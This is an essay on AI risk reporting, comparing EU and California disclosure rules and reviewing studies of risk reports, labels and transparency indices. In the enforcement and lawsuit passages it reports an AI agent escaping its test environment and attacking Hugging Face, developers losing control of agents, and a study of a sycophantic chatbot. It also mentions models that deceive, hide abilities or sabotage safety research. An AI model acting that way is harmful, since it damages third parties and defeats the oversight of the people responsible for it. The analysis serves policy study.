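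Some of this secrecy is justified, since details of weak safeguards can help attackers. Companies may also be franker with a regulator than with competitors and journalists. But if only the AI Office has read a report, buyers cannot use it to choose a safer product. They, along with researchers and the public, have to trust a small group of officials to understand the reports and act on them.

The Code partly compensates for this by helping outsiders publish their own findings. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially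 increase the risk. An evaluator could therefore publish a weakness that the developer left out of its public summary.

### One report on internal use

Developers use their strongest models internally before selling them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks and was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, a model might write code for its successors or have access to valuable systems, while no customer or outside researcher can test it.

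California, New York and the EU all address the risk from internal use of models, but on different schedules. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 5 January and releases it on 16 February. If the developer sends California a summary at the end of each quarter, the first to cover this model arrives on 31 March, six weeks after the release. The EU's Model Report is due on the day of release, or about three weeks later with an extension. Neither California nor the EU necessarily receives a report on the model while it is used only internally.

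The duty to create a Model Report begins when a developer places a model on the market, so a developer need not write one for a model it never releases. Its reports on other models should describe how it plans to use AI in developing them, but that description need not assess the risks of the unreleased model. California's summaries cover internal use whether or not the developer later releases the model.

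Maheshwari and colleagues propose one standard for internal-use reports that would suit all three regimes. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing why this is safe. In the example above, the report would be ready on 5 January. To limit the work, the developer could generally report on only its most capable or highest-risk internal model.

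The proposal breaks the danger into three risk factors and two threat vectors, or routes to harm, one of which is the insider threat. A harmful outcome requires all three factors and at least one route. The developer reports indicators for each of the six combinations. Regulators would receive the insider-threat indicators in confidence, and the rest could appear in a public summary. If all three factors are necessary, reliable evidence that one is absent rules out the harm. Breaking the accounting firm's risks into hazard, exposure and vulnerability has the same advantage.

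A shared report would save developers from writing three separate ones and make it easier for regulators to compare companies. It would still have to cover the differences between the legal definitions of risk, and developers would need to submit it on the strictest schedule. A detailed document sent to several authorities could also leak from more places. These problems seem manageable, because a common core with a short supplement for each jurisdiction would deal with most of them.

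METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what an imaginary developer might write in a safety framework, the document that comes before the risk report. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies, and it includes sections on the contents and updating of Model Reports. Developers can copy its structure without waiting for the governments to agree on a form.

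### European enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Commission also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work.

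The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in these matters and is well placed to know, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

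One set of requests concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Code covers all of these subjects. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. It sent no request to others because it had already been in close contact with them.

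The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the AI Office, which is separate from the Model Documentation Form and the Model Report. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

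The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had already reported on 7 August, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), that it had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 models should have had one. Its count is hard to compare with the Commission's, because the lab counted models, while the Commission counted companies and included some that had not answered its questions about copyright. A practical advantage of a compulsory public form is that outsiders can see who has not filled it in. Nobody outside the AI Office could make a similar count of missing Model Reports. Publication does not guarantee quality, though, and Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers supplied only cursory information.

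A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv. Mondaq reports that the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The same limit applies to incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can also test a model itself, demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

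### Fixed forms or freedom for developers

Singer and colleagues argue for giving developers some latitude because AI changes quickly and companies have much of the technical expertise. Early rules may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify what they say. The evidence can then inform later rules. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and say California still has to decide how detailed company frameworks should be.

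A recent incident supports the worry about fixing a form too early. According to Boursorama, in July 2026 an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. A form drafted in 2023 might have included detailed questions about offensive language but none about whether the test environment had an internet connection. To avoid such gaps, the Code requires signatories to identify risks beyond the four it names.

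This approach needs someone to verify compliance. ARI, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to do this, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Their position deserves some scrutiny because contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the SB 53 reports. But they moved after working on the report, and they went to both sides of the relationship it describes, the developers and the state.

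Common forms would also help developers that operate in many jurisdictions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state and international rules that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. It also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If each state chose its own headings and deadlines, a company could spend more time reformatting evidence than producing it. The federal government, which might set a single standard, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

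California may soon set baseline AI safety standards itself instead of leaving them to developers. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state do this and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but in September Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent assessments and a register of AI auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

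Regulators can resolve much of the disagreement by separating facts from arguments. The model version, test scores, number of questions, testers' access and list of withheld items can go into fixed fields without restricting how a company manages risk. The case for why a model is safe enough to release is harder to standardise, because it may rest on the model's limited abilities at one company and on strong monitoring at another. Regulators could standardise the factual fields now and leave the format of the safety argument open, provided that developers state what would prove the argument wrong. The EU already has fixed fields in its documentation form and an open justification in its Model Report, but it has not yet combined them.

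## How risk reports affect the people who read them

Regulators can decide what goes into a risk report, but they cannot make readers understand it or use it well. Few studies have observed readers making real decisions. Most have asked whether people found a document clear or trusted a product, or have given them a hypothetical decision, because these are easier to measure.

### Comprehension

Most of the evidence on comprehension is readers' own opinions of how clear a document was. Rao and colleagues collected such opinions when they tested RiskRAG, their software for drafting risk reports from similar models' cards and incident records. They recruited 50 AI developers in the US, all men under 40, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

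Each developer read a RiskRAG report on one language model and the risk sections of the ordinary model card for another. The imagined use was a chatbot that helps an employer rank or filter job applicants. After reading one of the documents, the developers wrote an email asking their manager to approve the model. They rated both documents from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | RiskRAG | Model card | Clear difference? |
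|---|---|---|---|
| It covers a wide range of risks | 4.46 | 3.40 | Yes |
| It offers clear strategies for reducing risks | 4.08 | 3.08 | Yes |
| It is relevant to the use | 4.27 | 4.04 | No |
| It explains risks in a way that is easy to understand | 4.17 | 3.75 | No |

Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG. Its clearest advantages were in the risks and mitigations it covered. The difference in ease of understanding could have been due to chance. A high rating for clear mitigations does not mean anyone has implemented them.

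Shorter documents seem easier to follow. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides et al., 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which people without technical training found long model cards harder to understand than short ones. However, the short cards made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A developer who wants to look trustworthy therefore has some reason to publish a long card, even though readers understand it less well.

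Even a label with four short phrases can confuse people. In Switzerland, researchers interviewed 12 members of the public about a label for digital services that have passed an audit. Eleven indicated that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction". *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with seals on AI systems. Participants understood seals for verification least, although verification was what they most wanted. Public demand for a certificate is therefore poor evidence that people know what it means.

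Questions with right answers would test comprehension better than clarity ratings do. For example, researchers could ask readers of the report on the accounting firm's invoice assistant whether the email filter also covers links to shared files. The study of chemical data sheets, which found that workers understood about 60% of the contents, gives a much firmer result than a clarity rating of 4.17 out of 5.

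### Stated trust

Researchers have studied trust mainly with certification labels, which are much shorter than risk reports. The Swiss team followed its interviews with a survey of 302 people. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both uses from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated them again as if the AI had earned the label.

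| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label raised trust by about nine points when the stakes were high and by just under seven when they were low. This difference is small, and people already trusted the low-stakes uses more, so those ratings had less room to rise. All participants rated the AI without the label first, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation behind the label paid for part of the sample but had no role in the research.

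de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the guessing problem in three experiments by showing the label to some people and not to others. They borrowed a scenario from the Swiss survey and called it MyJob, a fictional system that decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Among 128 people whom they found through social media and direct messages, the label raised trust by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. It raised people's intention to use such a system by 1.1 points.

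The next experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. This label raised trust by about half a point more than the simple label did. It gave no evidence of how well MyJob met the requirements, so participants were responding only to the list and the certifier's assurance.

The last experiment had 846 participants, mostly in the UK, who roughly matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some rated high-stakes systems, which judge job or university applications, and others rated low-stakes systems, which recommend music or television series. The label raised trust by 0.8 to 0.9 points and intention to use by about 0.6, and these effects did not clearly differ between high and low stakes. Since the Swiss survey also found only a small difference, it is doubtful that labels matter much more when the stakes are high.

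Seeing the label also lowered people's trust in the competence of an unlabelled system they rated afterwards, by about 0.3 points compared with people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was lower by a similar amount. A careful small company that cannot afford an audit could therefore lose customers. But de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no label, and shoppers rarely see such a notice, so the effect may be weaker in a real market.

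Graded labels can lower trust as well as raise it. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people a fictional smart fridge and a fictional voice assistant with one of three grades for data security and privacy, similar to the Nutri-Score nutrition grades on European food. Trust rose with the grade. Before participants had seen any grades, they trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with the middle grade.

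This result gives developers a reason to hide a poor grade. If customers treat a missing label as average, a developer whose product would get the lowest grade does better by not applying for one. A compulsory label prevents this, as would a public notice that a product has no label.

Not every study finds that labels work. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that a specialised foundation and a panel of experts had checked the labelled system. That description may have given them confidence in the issuer that a seal alone would not.

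### More trust or more accurate trust

A label that makes people trust a bad product does harm. The positive results above cannot show whether this happens, because the products did not exist. MyJob never judged a real application, so nobody can say whether a trust score of five out of seven was too high or too low.

To see why the difference matters, suppose an employer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about job applicants with advice from an AI system, and cannot tell which advice is wrong. Without a label, the employer follows 60% of the advice and does the opposite of the rest. With a label, the employer follows 80%.

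| Quality of the system | Correct decisions without a label | Correct decisions with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80 times in 100 | 56 | 68 |
| Right 40 times in 100 | 48 | 44 |

When a certification label makes readers trust an AI system more, their decisions improve if the system is good and get worse if it is bad. An experiment on such labels therefore needs to include both kinds of system and count correct decisions rather than ask people how much they trust the AI. If the label raises trust equally in both, readers depend entirely on the certifier not to give it to bad systems.

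Researchers could also vary how strict the certifier is by telling half the participants that most careless vendors can get the certificate, and the other half that few can. People whose trust is accurate would respond more strongly to the strict certificate than to the easy one. If both groups responded equally, the certificate would be raising trust without making it more accurate.

The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people take the issuer into account, though they may still be wrong about which issuers are strict. More worryingly, Pfeuffer found that labels in words produced more trust than graphical labels for the same grades, so trust depended partly on the label's design.

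*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes a theory that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If the theory is right, labels have the most influence where people have the least reason to trust the product. Investment advice would be a good setting for testing this, since the amount of money people invest on the advice shows how much they rely on it.

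### Quality of reasoning

A reader who can explain a decision well has at least used the report. In their 2025 study, Bogucka and colleagues tested how well people could do this by asking 235 people in the US to write emails for or against two fictional supermarket systems: a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

Each participant read a full impact assessment report on one system and a short card on the other. The card presented much the same information in brief phrases and grids, along with the system's risk level under the EU AI Act and contact details for complaints. Developers and compliance experts emailed an ethics committee, while members of the public emailed the organisation that had installed the system. Two of the researchers rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

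| Group | Rating with report | Rating with card | Effect size | Time saved with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1.33 | 1 min 35 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.19 | 2 min 31 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 0.91 | 1 min 8 s |

The effect size is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1 means that the average email written with the card is rated higher than about 84% of those written with the report. Effects this large are unusual. Members of the public who used the card scored higher on average than developers and compliance experts who used the full report.

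Part of the advantage probably comes from how the researchers defined a good email. They gave credit for describing the context, making a clear recommendation and discussing risks and mitigations. The card has separate headings for most of these subjects, so a writer could do well by taking a point from each. Compliance experts included only slightly more arguments with the card (3.26 on average, compared with 2.95), yet their ratings rose by more than a point. The card seems to have helped them more with organising their arguments than with finding new ones.

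A highly rated email can also reach the wrong conclusion. Participants could support or oppose either system, so a well-argued email could recommend one that harms customers. Some participants worried that the card was too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports, particularly when a company has to prove it complies with the law. A card with a link to the full report would serve both purposes.

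RiskRAG's second experiment also measured reasoning. Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose an AI model for a media company. In one task the model would describe photographs for web pages, and in the other it would turn speech into subtitles. Participants first chose between two models based on short descriptions and explained their choice. They then read about a real incident, read either RiskRAG reports or ordinary model cards on both models, and could change their choice. Each participant did one task with RiskRAG reports and the other with model cards.

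Three of the researchers counted the risks and mitigations in each final explanation and rated how well it weighed the model's risks against its benefits. Developers did better on all three measures with RiskRAG. Designers named more risks and weighed them better against the benefits, but did not clearly suggest more mitigations. Media professionals also scored somewhat higher with RiskRAG, though the difference could be due to chance. That is disappointing, because they were the intended users of both applications and knew less about AI than the developers.

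A RiskRAG report lists risks beside mitigations, so its readers have more material to repeat. Counting the risks in an explanation does not show that they are real, and RiskRAG sometimes lists false ones. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs helped design both RiskRAG and the card, and members of each team scored the participants' writing. Another team should repeat the experiments, ideally with some false risks added to the reports to see whether readers notice.

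### Simulated choices

The same RiskRAG experiment recorded whether people changed their choice of model after reading:

| Group | Switched after ordinary cards | Switched after RiskRAG reports |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 76% | 82% |
| Designers | 62% | 70% |

The differences amount to two developers and three designers. Media professionals did not switch more often with RiskRAG. More strikingly, most developers and designers switched whichever document they read. Everyone also read about an incident and was invited to reconsider, and either could have prompted the change. To separate these influences, the researchers would need another group that was invited to reconsider but read neither about the incident nor a report.

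Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so neither was the right choice and switching between them was not an improvement. This let them study how people weighed strengths against risks, but not whether a report leads people to the safer model. To test that, they would need to pair a suitable model with one that has a serious weakness for the task, and count how many people choose the suitable one.

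Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading RiskRAG reports. Rao and colleagues interpret this as greater caution and link it to the reports' concrete examples of harm. But confidence also fell after people read ordinary cards, and the further drop with RiskRAG was small enough to be due to chance. Lower confidence was reasonable here because the two models were about equally good. If one had been clearly better, a useful report should have made people more confident. RiskRAG had no clear effect on how long people took to decide.

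The trust people report can also differ from how they behave. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter users and agree with them. Participants talked to the chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Some saw no label, and others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

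The plain notice made no clear difference to how people saw the chatbot. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18, which are small compared with those in the card study. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much people accepted the chatbot's advice, and people felt just as understood by it as without one. Someone can therefore read a warning, believe it and still be influenced by the product. Evaluators of risk reports should measure what readers do next as well as what they think of the product.

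Stated willingness to pay has a similar weakness. Participants told Pfeuffer that they would pay more for a fridge or voice assistant with a better grade, and the amount rose with the difference in grades, but nobody spent any money. Shoppers who have to pay may care less about privacy, or may not look at the label.

### Real choices

Liang and colleagues studied behaviour outside the laboratory by adding model cards to Hugging Face. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

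For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and checked whether the models with new cards had gained more than the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affects all the models equally, such as a general rise in the site's popularity.

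In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison group. In the second, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no clear change. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, nearly all of it from the 16 models in the second batch.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads and would also have affected the comparison models. The cards may have worked better for some kinds of model than others, or chance may explain much of the second result. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

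Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people were choosing models more safely. Suppose developers download a speech recognition model 100 times a week. The model suits their purpose in 60 cases but not in the other 40, perhaps because their customers speak a language it handles badly. The table compares two possible cards for this model.

| | Suitable downloads | Unsuitable downloads | Total |
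|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Card with good installation instructions | 77 | 52 | 129 |
| Card with a clear warning about languages | 66 | 10 | 76 |

The card with instructions increases downloads by 29%, but two in five downloads still go to people who should not use the model. The card with a warning reduces downloads by 24% and prevents most bad matches. Someone who counted only downloads would rank the instructions first and might conclude that the warning had failed. The cards in the real experiment covered many subjects, so we cannot tell from total downloads whether readers responded to information about risk, clearer instructions or a more professional-looking page.

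A better field experiment would give some models a full card and others a card without the risk section. Researchers could then count how many public applications built on each model fall within the developer's recommended uses. They would miss private applications, but they would learn something about whether models are suitable for the ways people use them, which download counts cannot measure.

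Researchers need a different kind of study to learn how risk reports affect corporate buyers. A developer can download a free model in minutes and delete it the same day, while a hospital may spend months choosing a product with its doctors, lawyers and security staff, and can ask the vendor for evidence or better contract terms. The compliance experts in the card study did the most similar work, but they wrote about fictional systems for a few minutes and had no vendor to question.

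A large public purchaser could run a suitable experiment during its normal work. Its reviewers would receive a standardised risk report on each product for a randomly chosen set of purchases, and only the vendors' usual documents for the rest. Researchers could record which products the reviewers rejected, which safeguards they demanded in the contract and what went wrong over the following year. Independent testers would also have to examine the rejected products to establish whether the reports had helped the purchaser avoid bad products or had led it to reject good ones.

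## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Risk reports could reduce harm even if no buyer reads them, provided that having to publish them changes how developers work. Suppose a new law makes the developer of applicant-ranking software publish how often it shortlists equally qualified men and women. The developer might publish the figures and retrain the software to narrow the gap, and fewer qualified women might then miss out on interviews. But publishing a bad figure doesn't guarantee that the developer will improve the software, and improving it won't help applicants if employers have already stopped following its rankings.

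Each result needs its own kind of evidence:

| Result | Convincing evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish more | Answers to the same questions from the same companies before and after a new rule, alongside companies it does not cover | New questions, new companies, or facts that have moved from one document to another |
| Developers change their safety practice | Dated internal records of a decision and the reasons for it, or outside tests before and after | The company's own account, or a change it had already planned |
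| Harm falls | Counts of harm from somebody other than the developer, with a comparison group | A trend that would have happened anyway, or harm that nobody records |

Researchers have repeatedly measured how much AI developers publish. They have much less evidence on developers' safety practices, and the best evidence on harm comes from other industries.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

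Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose about their main model, such as the energy used to train it or their thresholds for unacceptable risk. Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, hoped that comparing companies with their competitors would motivate them to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

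| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports that the companies submitted | Reports from seven companies; researchers' search for the other six, with help from an AI agent |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |

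*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the progress of 2024 had reversed. The average score had risen by 21 points and then fallen most of the way back. There is no sign of a 2026 edition, and in October 2026 Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as being in its third edition.

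Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last in this group, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Meta's score rose from 54 to 60 and then dropped to 31, while OpenAI's fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025 and now leads the six.

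Part of the fall in the average comes from changes in method. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so the newcomers explain roughly half of the fall. Some questions also became harder. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore lose points. Other questions became easier. For example, a developer can now get credit for explaining that its cloud supplier holds the missing energy figures.

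Scores also depend on how researchers collect the information. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of its 37-point fall may come from missing information that it would otherwise have supplied. After Wan and colleagues sent out the first scores for 2025, participating companies raised theirs by almost ten points on average by sending corrections and additions. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points from 2024 to 2025, which is too little to interpret.

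Individual cases are better evidence of a real decline because they do not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments.

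The 2024 edition also provides the clearest evidence that outsiders can get companies to publish more. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators in their reports for the index. Some of this was minor, such as a statement that a company had not paid people to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Companies might have published some of this information anyway, but probably not in a report organised around the researchers' 100 indicators.

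The effect didn't last. The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before. One company declined because it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another because its staff were too busy. A third company thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do. Companies seem to respond to public ranking more by avoiding the bottom of the table than by competing for the top. Wan and colleagues suggest that this explains why the five largest American developers in the index all scored in the middle.

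Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not. The Code probably didn't cause this, because the participating companies had chosen their models and prepared their reports before it came out in July 2025. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

### California's first year

Two California disclosure laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and SB 53 requires the safety frameworks and transparency reports described earlier. Since no edition of the index covers this period, most of the evidence comes from how individual companies responded and from disputes about particular models.

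AB 2013 did get companies to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries, as the legal scholar Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law instead. AB 2013 covers training data, one of the subjects on which companies had been most secretive. In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Anthropic had each scored at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing power and other inputs. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company can comply without answering most of the index's questions.

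SB 53 turned companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties, and the first public allegation that a company had broken one came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at this level against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

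OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only for a model that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

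The dispute is evidence that publication helps outsiders hold a company to its word, because the Midas Project could compare a new model with a written promise within days. It also shows how much a company can benefit from ambiguity in its own commitments. There would have been much less to argue about if the framework had named the test for long-range independence and the score that would trigger the safeguards.

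A law that penalises companies for breaking their safety commitments may also lead them to commit to less. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described its standard as very low because a company can adopt any plan, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) adds that no company received a grade above C+. SB 53 may have made companies more cautious about making commitments, but commercial competition would explain the timing equally well.

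After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, critics again asked whether the company had broken its promises. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model seemed to have reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company must have further safeguards in place before it continues development.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far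 below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

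The case suggests that routine reports leave out a lot. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal powers has had trouble getting a full account, and readers of a public summary will probably learn less.

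### Changes inside companies

Writing a report could improve a developer's practice before anybody reads it. For example, the developer of the accounting firm's invoice assistant might check whether its email filter covers links to shared files in order to answer a question on the form, find that it does not, and fix it.

The experiments on whether disclosure changes what developers do are small, and mostly don't test the question directly. *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) asked 23 engineers to think aloud as they used a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who were given a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the other 12, but they were reading a document that somebody else had written. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) came closer with a tool that nudges data scientists to complete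 a model card while they work, especially the parts on ethics. They reported that it improved the documentation in a laboratory study.

Neither experiment shows that anyone went on to build a safer product. An engineer can notice that a dataset underrepresents older people, describe the problem well and release the model anyway. Developers who copy an old card may not notice the problem at all. Researchers could test whether disclosure leads to safer products by randomly assigning development teams to complete either a full risk report or a short technical form before release. Testers who did not know which document each team had completed would then look for faults in the finished models.

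Some organisations that filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire have said that it helped their departments agree on who was responsible for what. This is plausible, since answering a question about incident response may involve the legal, security and engineering teams. But these organisations volunteered, and they have reason to describe the exercise as worthwhile. Agreeing on who is responsible for a safeguard also doesn't necessarily improve it.

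A recent sequence of events involving Anthropic looks at first like stronger evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development, and said in a review that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and the company said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

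The dates alone do not show that METR's criticism forced the admission. Anthropic had decided which parts of METR's assessment to redact, so it knew the findings before 5 November, and the five-day gap is weak evidence. METR also worked from Anthropic's own data, so the company's staff could have reached the same conclusion themselves. The flotation is another possible cause, because companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important risks, and the filing had its own timetable.

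Internal records could help show whether METR's review influenced Anthropic's statement. If Anthropic drafted the statement before METR shared its findings, METR probably did not cause it. If an early draft denied that the company had met the threshold and a later one cited METR's analysis, that would be strong evidence of METR's influence. Even then, the statement would show only that Anthropic had disclosed more. To show a change in safety practice, somebody would have to identify a safeguard that Anthropic added because of the review.

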